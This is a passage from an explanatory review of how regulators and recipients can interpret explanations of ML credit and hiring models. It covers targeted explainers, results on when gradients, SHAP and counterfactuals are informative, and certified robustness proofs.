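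A mandate often makes society better off in this model, but requiring full explanations can leave both firms and customers worse off. If explanation is optional, firms can offer different amounts of it, which reduces price competition and can suit customers with different preferences. Sometimes an unregulated market does just as well. These results assume that the explanations are genuine and that customers benefit from them. They concern how much explanation a market will supply, and they don't help an examiner decide whether to believe a particular explanation.

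Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, do not assume good faith. They make a legal argument rather than model a formal game. They treat organisations that use algorithms to make decisions as agents of the public that may put their own interests first. These organisations often justify secrecy by saying that people would game their algorithms or competitors would steal them. Cofone and Strandburg accept that these risks can be real but argue against taking the claims at face value, since they can also hide bias or poor design.

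They propose looking first at a system's pattern of errors, which an organisation can disclose without helping anyone game the system. Suppose a lender wrongly refuses many good applicants but rarely approves a bad one. This could be reasonable caution, or the lender could be protecting itself from bad loans at the expense of the applicants it wrongly refuses. A strong imbalance between the two kinds of error, or a large difference in errors between social groups, would create a presumption in favour of further disclosure, which the lender could rebut.

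Such presumptions could partly fix the problems with unravelling. A bank can hide behind an innocent reason for silence because the examiner can't tell whether the reason is genuine. If the bank has to prove it, banks that are only pretending gain less from silence. Cofone and Strandburg also recommend giving different audiences different information, so a regulator could see details that competitors can't.

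### Which model fits which practice

The right way to interpret a clean explanation depends on what the bank was free to do:

| What the bank does | Closest model | What a clean explanation is worth |
|---|---|---|
| Gives an assurance nobody can check | Cheap talk | Nothing, if the bank always wants approval |
| Runs a known test and decides whether to disclose the result | Verifiable disclosure | As much as the test itself |
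| Sends a true explanation without revealing what else it tried | Verifiable disclosure with unknown alternatives | Little, unless bad models rarely produce one |
| Designs a test, registers it and publishes the result | Persuasion with commitment | At most just enough to win approval |

A refused applicant usually receives a true explanation without knowing which other explanations the lender tried. Audits can come closer to verifiable disclosure if the examiner specifies the test. An industry body that proposes a standard explanation procedure is in much the same position as the prosecutor, because it can choose a lenient procedure before its members train their models.

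All of these valuations assume that recipients discount what an interested party tells them, and many may not. Most of the law students in Lakkaraju and Bastani's experiment trusted a bail model after seeing a surrogate that left out race and gender. In the postcode example, suppose every bank has run the test, but some recipients assume that a silent bank has an average penalty. If more than half of recipients assume this and the bank cares about the average of all recipients' estimates, a bank with a penalty of 15 will stay silent even though the other recipients suspect the worst.

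Credulity can also push approvals above the 60% ceiling. Suppose again that 30% of models are acceptable, and that a bank makes ten independent tries with the method that gives clean results for 90% of acceptable models and 20% of unacceptable ones. An examiner who thinks the bank tried only once will be 66% confident after seeing a clean explanation and will approve the model. The bank can produce a clean explanation for nearly all acceptable models and 89% of unacceptable ones, so this examiner approves about 92% of models and makes the right decision on only 38% of them. An examiner who ignored the explanations and refused every model would be right 70% of the time.

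## Regulation when the regulator sets the explanation

A regulator with legal powers can choose the explanation itself, rather than accept whatever a lender sends, and prohibit any model that gives the wrong result. In *Unpacking the Black Box*, Blattner, Nelson and Spiess (2021) work out how well this can succeed when a model is too complicated for the regulator to examine in full. They published an extended abstract at a 2022 conference on economics and computation, and the latest full version is a working paper from May 2024.

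### The part of the model that the regulator controls

In their model, the lender can choose any prediction function $f$, which turns an applicant's features $x$ into a score $f(x)$. The regulator sees only a linear surrogate, the regression of the scores on a small set $S$ of features:

$$Ef = \arg\min_{\beta}\; \mathbb{E}\bigl[(f(x) - x_S'\beta)^2\bigr]$$

Here $x_S$ contains the chosen features and a constant, $\beta$ contains their coefficients, and the expectation is an average over applicants. The explanation of a model with 500 features might consist of five coefficients and a constant. The regulator announces which coefficients it will accept, and the lender picks the model it likes best among those that comply.

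The lender wants the lowest average squared error. The regulator wants accuracy but also cares about something else, such as the difference in scores between two groups. In the main version, both parties know how the features relate to repayment, so the regulator's only disadvantage is that it sees just a summary of the model.

Proposition 1 of the paper describes the model that the lender then chooses:

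$$\hat f(x) = x_S'\beta^P + r^A(x)$$

The regulator requires the coefficients $\beta^P$. The remainder $r^A(x)$ is the lender's preferred model minus that model's own linear part. The lender therefore complies in the part that the explanation shows and follows its own preferences in the rest. It cannot use the remainder to undo a required coefficient, because any change correlated with the features in $S$ would show up in the regression.

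Blattner and colleagues illustrate this with a hiring manager who scores job applicants on two yes/no features, a college degree and gaps in the résumé. The manager wants to predict performance, and the company also wants a smaller difference between men's and women's scores. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of applicants have a degree, 30% have a gap, and the two are unrelated. The most accurate score adds 20 points for a degree and deducts 20 for a gap. (The paper also lets the features interact, which this example leaves out.) Degrees are equally common among men and women, but 20% of men and 40% of women have gaps, so men score four points higher on average. The company would prefer to deduct only 15 points for a gap, which would reduce the difference to three points.

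If the company asks for an explanation in terms of degrees, it controls a coefficient that nobody disputes, and the manager keeps deducting 20 points for gaps. It can insist on a 15-point deduction if it asks for an explanation in terms of gaps instead.

### Readable models or constrained explanations

The company could instead require a model simple enough to read. That would give the company complete control, but the simple model would ignore useful information. The table compares the options by the average squared distance between the resulting scores and the company's ideal scores.

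| What the company requires | Points for a degree | Points for a gap | Company's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20 | −20 | 5.25 |
| A model that uses only degrees | 20 | 0 | 47.25 |
| A model that uses only gaps | 0 | −15 | 100 |
| Any model, with an explanation in terms of degrees | 20 | −20 | 5.25 |
| Any model, with an explanation in terms of gaps | 20 | −15 | 0 |

Each loss is the variance of a feature times the squared error in its coefficient. The variance is 0.25 for degrees and 0.21 for gaps. For example, deducting five points too many for gaps gives a loss of $0.21 \times 5^2 = 5.25$.

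Theorem 1 gives the general condition. Let $f^A$ be the lender's ideal model and $f^P$ the regulator's. Allowing any model, with a constrained explanation based on the features in $S$, is better for the regulator than requiring a linear model based on the features in $T$ if and only if

$$\min_{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[(f^A(x) - f^P(x) - x_S'\beta)^2\bigr] \;<\; \min_{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[(f^P(x) - x_T'\beta)^2\bigr]$$

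The left side is the part of the disagreement that the explanation misses, and the right side is the part of the regulator's ideal model that the simple model can't reproduce. Complex models are better when the disagreement is easier to describe than the ideal model.

In the hiring example, with degrees as the only feature in both $S$ and $T$, the two sides are 5.25 and 47.25, so even the less useful explanation is better than the simple model. But if the company wanted to deduct only 5 points for a gap, the two figures would swap. The manager's preferred deduction would then be so far from the company's that banning the use of gaps would be better.

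The condition applies when the two parties want different predictions for the same person. They might instead agree on the predictions but care about different people. In another example from the paper, a company trains a medical screening model on its own sample of patients and sells it to a hospital whose patients have different medical histories. If the model is flexible enough to be right about every type of patient, the company and the hospital have no conflict. Requiring a simple model would create one, because a simple model has to be less accurate for some patients to be more accurate for others. This result assumes plenty of data. If the company's sample contains few patients like the hospital's, a flexible model may be poor for those patients.

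Rambachan, Kleinberg and colleagues (2020), in *An Economic Approach to Regulating Algorithms*, consider a regulator that can demand disclosure of the algorithm. They find that the best regulation then requires disclosure and does not restrict training. Blattner and colleagues' comparison matters when full disclosure is impossible, or when the regulator could not understand what it received.

### Explaining the disagreement

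Someone who wants a faithful summary of a model would normally choose the features that account for most of its behaviour. In the hiring example, they would choose degrees, which explain more of the variation in the manager's scores than gaps do ($0.25 \times 20^2 = 100$ compared with $0.21 \times 20^2 = 84$). This more faithful explanation does not help the company.

Theorem 2 shows that the regulator should choose the features that best describe the disagreement:

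$$S^* = \arg\min_{S}\;\min_{\beta}\;\mathbb{E}\bigl[(f^A(x) - f^P(x) - x_S'\beta)^2\bigr]$$

The search covers all sets of features up to a fixed size, such as five. Blattner and colleagues call the result a targeted explainer and the usual kind, which summarises average behaviour, an agnostic explainer.

The formula becomes simpler when the regulator's concern is a difference between groups. Suppose it would accept an increase of $\lambda$ in average squared error to reduce the difference in average scores by one point. Its ideal model is then

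$$f^P(x) = f^A(x) - \frac{\lambda}{2\bar g(1-\bar g)}\,\bigl(g(x) - \bar g\bigr)$$

Here $g(x)$ is the probability that someone with features $x$ belongs to the majority group, and $\bar g$ is the majority's share of all applicants. The regulator wants to lower the scores of people with features typical of the majority and raise the scores of people with features typical of the minority. The disagreement varies with $g(x)$, so the best explanation uses the features that best predict group membership, even if they are poor predictors of repayment.

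The hiring example treats men as the majority group, although there are equal numbers of men and women. Men make up 57% of applicants without a gap and 33% of applicants with one. With $\lambda = 10.5$, the company would subtract 1.5 points from applicants without gaps and add 3.5 points for applicants with them, which would reduce the deduction for a gap from 20 points to 15.

### Credit scores from 300,000 files

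Blattner and colleagues tried this on about 300,000 American credit bureau files of people who opened a credit card in 2012. A simulated lender used boosted trees to predict from 518 variables who would repay over the next two years, training on 80% of the files and testing on the rest. It approved anyone whose predicted chance of repayment was at least 85%. The researchers inferred from names and addresses who belonged to a racial or ethnic minority, but kept this information out of the lender's score.

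The explanation used five variables. For the agnostic version, the researchers picked variables that predict repayment, such as the share of a person's accounts that had ever been overdue. For the targeted version, they picked variables that predict minority status, such as the average credit card limit. Two variables appeared in both versions. The simple models were linear regressions, also on five variables.

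| Model | Majority's lead in approval rate (points) | Majority's lead in average score (points) | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lender's choice, unconstrained | 4.5 | 10.1 | 0.0934 |
| Lender's choice, agnostic explainer | 0.9 | 4.6 | 0.1025 |
| Lender's choice, targeted explainer | 0.0 | 4.0 | 0.1031 |
| Simple model, lender's choice | 1.8 | 6.2 | 0.1103 |
| Simple model, regulator's choice | 1.0 | 3.5 | 0.1142 |
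| Regulator's ideal complex model | −2.3 | 0.9 | 0.1077 |

For comparison, giving everyone the same average score would produce an error of about 0.130.

According to the paper's introduction, a simple model reduces the approval gap by only 1.0 point. In the results table, 1.0 point is the gap that remains under the regulator's simple model, so the reduction is about 3.5 points. Simple models therefore do much better on fairness than the introduction suggests, and the case against them here depends mainly on their larger errors.

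How the regulator should weigh the two depends on $\lambda$. The regulator's ideal model has an error 0.0143 higher than the lender's and a score gap 0.0921 smaller, which implies a $\lambda$ of about 0.31. If the regulator's total loss is the error plus $\lambda$ times the score gap, it is 0.125 both with no regulation and with the regulator's simple model. It falls to 0.117 with the agnostic explainer, 0.115 with the targeted one and 0.111 with the ideal model. By this calculation, constraining any sensible five-variable explanation takes the regulator more than half way to its ideal, and targeting adds a little more. The lender's error is slightly lower with the agnostic explainer, so the lender and the regulator would not quite agree on which to use.

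The simple models in this comparison are regressions on only five variables. A linear model with all 518 variables has an error of 0.0959, close to that of the boosted trees, so most of the lost accuracy comes from using so few variables, not from the linear formula. A commercial credit score alone has an error of 0.1031, the same as the model with the targeted explainer. Blattner and colleagues repeated the comparison with ten and twenty variables and found the same pattern. But a regulator that wanted readable models would probably allow a better one than a five-variable regression.

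### Preparing for a downturn

In the second application, the regulator worries about a recession. Blattner and colleagues added 50,000 files of people whose recent card applications had been rejected, and assumed that all of these people would repay in normal times and default in a recession. The regulator cares only about the model's accuracy in a recession, while the lender gives that accuracy a weight of 20%.

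| Model | Error in normal times | Error in a downturn |
|---|---|---|
| Lender's choice, unconstrained | 0.0932 | 0.1778 |
| Lender's choice, agnostic explainer | 0.1231 | 0.1564 |
| Lender's choice, targeted explainer | 0.1246 | 0.1555 |
| Simple model, lender's choice | 0.1044 | 0.1959 |
| Simple model, regulator's choice | 0.1333 | 0.1752 |
| Regulator's ideal complex model | 0.1305 | 0.1513 |

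Both explainers bring the downturn error most of the way to the regulator's ideal. Targeting makes little difference because similar variables predict default in normal times and in a downturn. The effect on lending is also small. An unconstrained lender approves 64.8% of the people who would default in a downturn, compared with 63.5% with the targeted explainer.

The paper describes complex models with constrained explanations as better for both sides, which is true if the alternative is the simple model the regulator would impose. Under the lender's own weighting, the error is 0.131 with the targeted explainer and 0.142 with the regulator's simple model. But the error is 0.123 with the simple model the lender would choose for itself, so a lender with that option would prefer it to a complex model with constrained explanations.

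In both applications, the lender is a computer program that complies exactly. The researchers replaced the linear part of its preferred score with the regulator's. In a 2021 draft, Blattner and colleagues planned a harder test, in which a neural network would distort its predictions as far as the explanation allowed. The 2024 version does not include this test, so the figures show what regulation could achieve with a lender that complies and aims for accuracy.

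### If the lender controls the explanation

The regulator's power over the model depends on whether the coefficients are calculated honestly. A lender that could invent them would report $\beta^P$ and keep its preferred model, and the approval gap would stay at 4.5 points. The regulator can prevent this by running the regression itself, which requires only a set of applicants and the model's score for each. It also has to make sure the lender uses the same model on real customers.

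*Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) is a more recent attempt to deal with dishonest providers. It treats regulation as a problem in mechanism design, the branch of economics that looks for rules under which self-interested people with private information still produce the outcome the designer wants. Because a provider may misreport what it knows, the regulator needs rules under which the provider's best strategy produces the outcome the regulator wants.

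An honest calculation is not enough if the lender can choose what to calculate. The hiring manager would offer the explanation based on degrees. That explanation is true and describes the scores better than the alternative, and the manager loses nothing by complying with any demand the company makes about it, since the two agree about degrees. A lender with 518 variables could likewise find five on which it and the regulator already agree.

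The lender can also make a deduction look smaller by choosing which applicants to include in the data. Suppose the manager deducts 30 points for a gap from applicants without degrees and nothing from those with them. If half of the applicants in the file have degrees, the regression gives an average deduction of 15 points. If the manager supplies a file in which 80% have degrees, the same regression gives 6. The regulator therefore needs to choose the applicants as well as the features, just as an examiner needs to choose the reference dataset for SHAP.

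### If the regulator knows less than the model assumes

To find the best explanation, the regulator needs to know where its interests and the lender's diverge. If it has only a rough idea, it can choose the features that work best on average across the possibilities. Blattner and colleagues extend Theorem 2 to this case in a 2023 version. If the regulator has no idea, it can use the agnostic explainer, which worked fairly well in the credit data but was useless in the hiring example.

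Organisations don't always know in advance what to look for. Cofone and Strandburg recall that Amazon built a model to screen CVs and discovered through testing that it disadvantaged women. A regulator that doesn't know what to look for could start with the error patterns that Cofone and Strandburg want organisations to disclose. If a lender wrongly refused far more people in one group than in another, the regulator could design the explanation around features that distinguish the two groups.

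Five coefficients may also be too few. In the 2021 draft, Blattner and colleagues show that a targeted explainer can bring about the regulator's ideal model only if the lender and regulator disagree on no more dimensions than the explanation has. Revealing one coefficient is enough if the lender wants to distort only that one, but if it wants to distort ten, an explanation with five leaves it some freedom. In the credit data, a score gap of 4.0 points remained under the targeted explainer, compared with 0.9 in the regulator's ideal model.

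The lender may also know more about repayment than the regulator does. The 2021 draft allows for this by giving the lender training data that the regulator hasn't seen. The regulator then has to weigh the lender's bias against its own ignorance. Suppose the company always wants to deduct five points less for a gap than the most accurate score would, but has to fix the deduction before anyone knows how well gaps predict performance this year. If the company's figure is typically wrong by $\sigma$ points, its expected loss is

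$$0.21 \times \sigma^2 \;\text{ if it fixes the deduction,}\qquad 0.21 \times 5^2 \;\text{ if it leaves the deduction to the manager}$$

Fixing the deduction helps only if $\sigma$ is below five. If the company were typically wrong by ten points, intervening would do four times as much damage as leaving the manager alone. If the manager shares the data, the company can calculate the right deduction.

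The main version of the model has a practical difficulty. To set the coefficients in the credit study, Blattner and colleagues first built the regulator's ideal model from the full data. A regulator that could do the same would already have a good credit model. It would need the lender only to run the model, or to add details that the regulator couldn't understand or wasn't allowed to see.

### Checking the model or its results

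A regulator could ignore the model and punish bad results, such as a high default rate. Blattner and colleagues argue that this is usually inefficient, because either reckless lending or a recession can cause a high default rate. Lenders that expect a fine in either case may refuse every risky applicant, including those the regulator would like them to accept. Fines can still be a useful addition to checking the model.

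Gillis, Nelson and Spiess (2025), in *Regulating Algorithms*, develop this into a general account of when to regulate. A rule can apply before training, for example by banning certain inputs, to the finished model before anyone uses it, or to the results afterwards. They see the most promise in rules for the finished model, and give explanations reported before deployment as an example. Such rules can take account of what the lender learned from its data, which a ban on inputs can't, and they don't penalise the lender for bad luck. Human loan officers can't be regulated this way, because nobody can write down in full how they will decide and test it in advance.

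Checking every model could cost a regulator more than it can afford. Gillis and colleagues therefore separate the stage a rule applies to from when someone checks compliance. A regulator could set a rule for finished models and investigate whether a lender followed it only if large disparities appeared later. This is cheaper, but some applicants will already have been refused before any investigation starts.

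### Explanations between opposed parties

Explanations work here even though the two parties' interests conflict, whereas Bordt and colleagues concluded that explanations fail under such conflicts. Much of the difference arises because the regulator chooses the five variables and the applicants. Once those are fixed, the regression has one correct answer for any given model (unless some variables duplicate each other), so the lender cannot choose among several defensible explanations.

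The regulator also uses the explanation to make lenders change their models, and the benefit comes from those changes. Every lender that wants approval will submit a model with the required coefficients, whatever its intentions, so a passing explanation doesn't show whether the lender can be trusted (its evidential weight is 1).

When the regulator knows who belongs to which group, the best targeted explainer is a regression of the scores on group membership. Its coefficient is the difference between the groups' average scores, the kind of direct measurement Bordt and colleagues recommend.

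The two papers disagree more clearly about requiring readable models. Bordt and colleagues advise it, but Theorem 1 supports that advice only when the lender and the regulator have a disagreement that is large or hard to describe. The lender in the theorem, however, has only a mild conflict with the regulator, because it wants accurate predictions and has no wish to harm anyone. A manager who wanted to keep women out could deduct the required 15 points for gaps and then penalise a third feature that is more common among women. If that feature were unrelated to gaps, the explanation in terms of gaps would not change.

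Even if the explanation were based directly on group membership, such a manager could still favour one group to some extent. Suppose the cut-off for an interview is 85, half of the men score 90 and half score 70, and every woman scores 80. Both groups average 80, so the explanation shows no difference between them, but the company interviews half of the men and none of the women.

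## When an explanation narrows down what the model can be

A company that compares only average scores can't tell the manager who favours some men from one who treats men and women alike, because both models produce the same explanation. How much an explanation reveals depends on which other models could have produced it. Günther and colleagues published a mathematical framework for this idea in 2025 and have since revised it. Their negative results assume that the provider computes every explanation exactly.

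### What the recipient can rule out

The framework begins with what the recipient already knows, which is that the model $f$ belongs to some class $\mathcal{F}$, such as all decision trees with at most three levels of splits. The recipient then learns the model's prediction for one case, $x_0$. The models that are still possible are those that make the same prediction:

$$\mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}} = \{g \in \mathcal{F} : g(x_0) = f(x_0)\}$$

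Next, the recipient receives the explanation $\mathcal{E}(f, x_0)$, which leaves

$$\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}} = \{g \in \mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}} : \mathcal{E}(g, x_0) = \mathcal{E}(f, x_0)\}$$

Günther and colleagues call an explanation non-trivial if it rules out at least one model. Almost any explanation does this. Suppose the explanation is the gradient, which lists how steeply the output changes with each feature. A decision tree's output is flat between splits, so its gradient is zero except at a split. If an applicant earning £30,000 receives a gradient of zero, the applicant can rule out trees that split at exactly £30,000. But a tree that splits a fraction of a penny lower could treat everyone else the same way as one of the excluded trees, so the applicant has learned nothing useful.

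The definition of an informative explanation is therefore stricter. Draw a random sample $S$ of $n$ other cases, and let $\mathcal{F}|_S$ be all the lists of predictions that models in $\mathcal{F}$ could make for them. The explanation is informative if, for a large enough sample,

$$\Pr_S\bigl(\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}}|_S \subsetneq \mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}}|_S\bigr) > 0$$

In words, there must be some chance that the explanation rules out a list of predictions about other people that was possible before.

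An explanation can be accurate without narrowing down what the model can be. If a bank tells an applicant with a score of 5 that the model gave them a score of 5, the explanation is faithful to the model, but the applicant already knew the score. Prior knowledge of the model class can also make an explanation uninformative. If the recipient knows that every model in the class is linear and knows the slopes they share, the gradient adds nothing.

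The 2025 version instead compared the two sets by their Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the models in a set can fit random labels. Any explanation that reduces this complexity is also informative under the newer definition, but the reverse is not always true. The revised version's negative results are therefore stronger.

### Straight lines and small wiggles

Suppose an examiner knows that a bank's score is linear in income (in thousands of pounds) and a postcode flag:

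$$\text{score} = w_1 \times \text{income} + w_2 \times \text{flag} + b$$

An applicant with an income of 30 and a flag of 1 gets a score of 5. Infinitely many combinations of $w_1$, $w_2$ and $b$ would produce this score. The bank then reports a gradient of 0.5 for income and −10 for the flag. These gradients are the weights $w_1$ and $w_2$, so $b = 5 - 15 + 10 = 0$. The examiner now knows the whole model, including the ten-point penalty for certain postcodes, and can predict any applicant's score.

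Now suppose the examiner knows only that the score is smooth and always within 0.01 points of some linear score. The bank could be using

$$\text{score} = 0.5 \times \text{income} - 10 \times \text{flag} - 0.01\,\sin\bigl(100 \times (\text{income} - 30)\bigr)$$

The last term repeats about every £63 of income and never changes a score by more than 0.01 points, so it changes almost no decisions. At an income of 30 the term is zero, and the applicant still scores 5. But its slope there is −1, so the gradient for income changes from 0.5 to −0.5. An examiner who relied on the gradient would conclude that earning more lowers the score.

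A different wiggle could change the gradient while affecting the scores just as little. Günther and colleagues prove that gradients are completely uninformative for this class of nearly linear models, although they are informative for linear ones.

The recipient also needs a limit on how quickly the model's slope can change. Knowing that the model is never very steep doesn't help, because its slope could still change abruptly next to the applicant.

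### Results for the main types of explanation

The framework gives similar results for other types of explanation. An anchor is a rule that keeps the decision the same in similar cases, though it may allow a stated share of exceptions. How much a counterfactual narrows down what the model can be depends on whether the provider guarantees that no smaller change would have altered the decision.

| Explanation | Uninformative if the model could be | Informative if the recipient knows the model is |
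|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Any smooth function, even with a limit on steepness | A smooth function with limits on steepness and on how fast the slope changes |
| SHAP | A tree of any depth, or a sum of such trees with one feature each | A tree of limited depth |
| Anchor with exceptions | A tree of any depth | A tree of limited depth |
| Anchor without exceptions | – | A tree of any depth |
| Counterfactual without a guarantee | A tree of any depth, or any continuous function | A tree of limited depth, or a function of limited steepness if the provider also reports the counterfactual's score |
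| Counterfactual guaranteed to be the nearest | – | A tree of any depth, or any continuous function |

The result for sums of one-feature trees is surprising because each SHAP attribution in such a model exactly equals the feature's actual contribution to the score minus its average contribution. But if the trees can have any depth, knowing how much an income of £30,000 contributes doesn't help predict how much £31,000 would contribute.

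The two explanations that narrow down the model without a limit on its complexity both describe its decisions across a whole region. If the nearest counterfactual is a certain distance from the applicant, everyone closer than that gets the same decision. Most software can't guarantee that its counterfactual is the nearest, because it stops searching once it finds a good one. Checking only single-feature changes doesn't solve this. The software might correctly report that £15,000 more income is the smallest single-feature change that alters the decision, but a much smaller change to income and age together could also alter it.

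Collecting more explanations doesn't help if the model can be arbitrarily complicated. Günther and colleagues extend their negative results to any finite number of explanations, apart from overlapping anchors, which can combine into a rule without exceptions. So applicants who pool their letters could learn from them only if they know something about the type of model. In the earlier example, two applicants could catch out the bank because it claimed to use a linear score, yet one needed a higher income and the other a lower one.

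### Why SHAP reveals nothing about a deep tree

The proof for SHAP shows how a model's predictions can change while an explanation stays the same. To explain a case, SHAP combines some of the case's feature values with values from the reference data. The attributions therefore depend only on the model's overall average output and its output at points that share at least one feature value with the explained case.

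Let $f$ be the bank's tree and $g$ any other tree that gives the applicant the same score. The aim is to build a third tree that has the explanation of $f$ but makes the same predictions as $g$ for a random sample of people:

1. Draw the sample. If every feature varies continuously, the probability that anyone in it has exactly the applicant's income, or exactly the same value of any other feature, is zero.
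2. Start with $f$ and put a small box around each person in the sample. Make the boxes small enough to avoid every point that shares a value with the applicant.
3. Inside each box, replace the output of $f$ with the prediction that $g$ makes for that person.
4. These changes may shift the average output, so adjust the output in one other region to restore it.

The new tree has the same average as $f$ and the same output on every input SHAP evaluates, so it has the same attributions. It also matches $g$ for everyone in the sample. Since $g$ could be any tree that gives the applicant the same output as $f$, the explanation hasn't ruled out any predictions for the sample.

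The adjustment in the last step can be tiny. Suppose outputs range from −1 to 1, the sample has 1,000 people, and each box has a one in a billion chance of containing a new applicant. The boxes then shift the average by at most 0.000002. Changing the output by 0.0002 in a region that contains 1% of applicants is enough to cancel that shift.

Every box needs extra splits, so the construction fails if the tree has limited depth. A tree with $K$ levels has at most $2^K$ different outputs. Once the sample has used them all, none are left to restore the average.

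The proof also fails if some features have only a few possible values. With a yes/no feature, perhaps half of the sample will share the applicant's answer, so the boxes can't avoid them. The theorem therefore doesn't cover credit data with many yes/no features, although SHAP may still reveal very little about a complicated model of that data.

### Features that always match

Limiting the model's complexity may not be enough if the data occupy only a thin part of the space of possible inputs. Suppose two features always match, as postcode and branch did when everyone from certain postcodes used one branch. Half of people are high on both features and half are low on both. The model gives 1 to the first group and −1 to the second, so its average output is 0.

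If SHAP fills in absent features from the reference dataset, it also runs the model on mixed cases, which never occur in reality. Let $u$ be the output when only the first feature is high, and $w$ the output when only the second is high. For a person who is high on both, the attributions are

$$\phi_1 = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{4}(u - w), \qquad \phi_2 = \tfrac{1}{2} - \tfrac{1}{4}(u - w)$$

| Output if only the first is high | Output if only the second is high | Attribution to the first | Attribution to the second |
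|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| −1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

For any real person, all three models give the same output. The split between the two features depends entirely on the model's outputs for people who don't exist.

Günther and colleagues study models that are constant on each square of a grid. They prove that when all the data lie on the diagonal, SHAP reveals nothing about the model's predictions for real cases to a recipient who already knows the average output. When the data fill the whole grid, SHAP is informative for the same type of model. Real features are rarely perfect copies of each other, but the closer they come, the more SHAP depends on combinations of feature values that few applicants have.

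### An earlier impossibility result

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) reached a related conclusion in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. They asked whether attributions can be used to answer a particular question about a model, such as whether raising a feature would raise the output. Their theorem covers attribution methods that are complete and linear, including SHAP. A method is complete, or locally accurate, if its attributions add up to the output minus the model's average output. It is linear if, when the model is a sum of one-feature functions, each feature gets the attribution it would get on its own.

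A one-feature example shows the problem. Suppose the reference dataset contains four people with different incomes, and the applicant earns £30,000:

| Model | Score at £20,000 | Score at £30,000 | Score at £40,000 | Score at £50,000 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady rise | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 25 |
| Dip in the middle | 30 | 20 | 10 | 40 | 25 |

With only one feature, completeness determines the attribution, which is $20 - 25 = -5$ for both models. Someone who saw it might advise the applicant to earn more, but earning £10,000 more would add ten points under the first model and subtract ten under the second.

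Bilodeau and colleagues prove that this can happen for any feature and any attribution value if the class of models is rich enough, as ordinary neural networks are. They express the result as a test that uses the attribution to decide whether a model has some property. Sensitivity is the lowest probability of flagging a model that has the property, and specificity is the lowest probability of clearing one that doesn't. For complete and linear methods,

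$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

Guessing at random could work as well as using the attribution. If a test has at least an 80% chance of flagging any model that relies on a watermark, it is about as likely to flag some models that ignore the watermark.

People do draw conclusions that this theorem gives reason to doubt. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials in which researchers took near-zero Shapley values to mean that certain eligibility rules had no effect on the measured benefit of treatment.

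Gradients can be used to answer the same question if the change is small enough. This is consistent with the wiggle example because the change may have to be so small that no other applicant falls within that range. The gradient then correctly describes the model's behaviour right next to the applicant but gives no information about its predictions for other people.

Attributions can fail even when the model is simple. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves an impossibility result for very simple functions with a single group of correlated features. It also proves a positive result for attributions to groups of features, which suggests reporting a joint attribution when features overlap.

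### How tight a bound has to be

An explanation on its own proves nothing about an unrestricted model's other predictions unless it describes a whole region of inputs. In the 2025 version of their paper, Günther and colleagues found it hard to imagine that local explanations in their current form could satisfy Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, which gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions.

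A verified limit on the model's complexity can make explanations useful again, but only if it is tight enough. Suppose the slope of the score can change by at most $\beta$ for each unit of distance. Then for any other case $x$,

$$\bigl|f(x) - f(x_0) - \nabla f(x_0)^{\top}(x - x_0)\bigr| \le \frac{\beta}{2}\,\lVert x - x_0\rVert^2$$

The expression inside the bars on the left is the error from treating the model as a straight line. In the bank example, the applicant scores 5, needs 20, and has an income gradient of 0.5 points per £1,000, so a straight line would put the required rise in income at £30,000. After that rise, the score could differ from 20 by up to $450\beta$ points.

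| Limit on $\beta$ | Possible scores after a £30,000 rise | Smallest rise certain to be enough |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | £30,000 |
| 0.001 | 19.55 to 20.45 | About £31,000 |
| 0.01 | 15.5 to 24.5 | None |
| 0.1 | −25 to 65 | None |

All of these limits make the gradient formally informative, but only the first two let the applicant rely on it. Limiting a decision tree's depth works in the same way, since a tree with three levels has at most eight different outputs, while one with 20 levels can have more than a million. Günther and colleagues accept that an informative explanation isn't always helpful, and they leave open how much information a recipient needs in practice.

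The limit also has to suit the recipient's question. Bilodeau and colleagues show that limiting how steep a model can be does not make SHAP reliable for their tests, although it does let someone with enough queries get the answer directly from the model. A smooth model can also be unfair. The linear score with the ten-point postcode penalty is very simple, but that only makes the penalty easier to find.

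Providers can also attach a limit to the explanation rather than restrict the whole model. Günther and colleagues prove that gradients become informative if the provider also reports a radius around the input and a limit on how fast the gradient changes within it. The model can be as complicated as the provider likes outside that radius. However, the recipient needs to know that the reported limit is true.

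### Who can certify the bound

A bank could state that its model is smooth or shallow, but if nobody can check this, a bank with a complicated model can make the same claim. An examiner can't confirm the claim by querying the model at a finite number of points, because the model could be smooth at all of them and erratic in between.

An examiner who has the model can count the levels in a single tree. But a boosted model of 500 six-level trees could need up to 3,000 levels if rewritten as one tree, so a bank that truthfully reports a depth of six may be describing a very complicated model. A regulator could limit the depth of the combined tree, which is a weaker requirement than a model that people can read.

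A provider can now prove some limits on a neural network's behavior without revealing the network. *Certified but Private* (Zhong, Merbaum and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called PANDA that uses zero-knowledge proofs, which are cryptographic proofs that convince someone a statement is true without revealing the private information behind it. The provider first publishes a commitment, a code that fixes the network's weights without disclosing them. It then proves that the network's classification of a particular input stays the same when any or all of the input's features change by up to $\varepsilon$.

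PANDA checks this with an existing method called CROWN, which works through the network one layer at a time. It encloses each curved function in the network between two straight lines and uses them to calculate how far the output could move. The provider can do the slow search for good lines privately, because the proof only has to confirm that the chosen lines enclose the curve. For a network with 2.9 million parameters, the provider needed five minutes to produce a proof and the recipient ten seconds to check it. Zhong and colleagues report that this network is more than 10,000 times the size that earlier systems could handle.

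Such a proof is informative for any class of models because it establishes the decision for a whole region. It could also show that no counterfactual exists within a certain distance, which ordinary search software can't guarantee. It doesn't limit how quickly the slope changes inside the region, so it doesn't make a gradient reliable. Each proof covers only the area around one case, and a bank could satisfy a very small $\varepsilon$ with almost any model. CROWN's limits can be looser than the true ones, so a bank that fails to produce a proof may still have a stable model.

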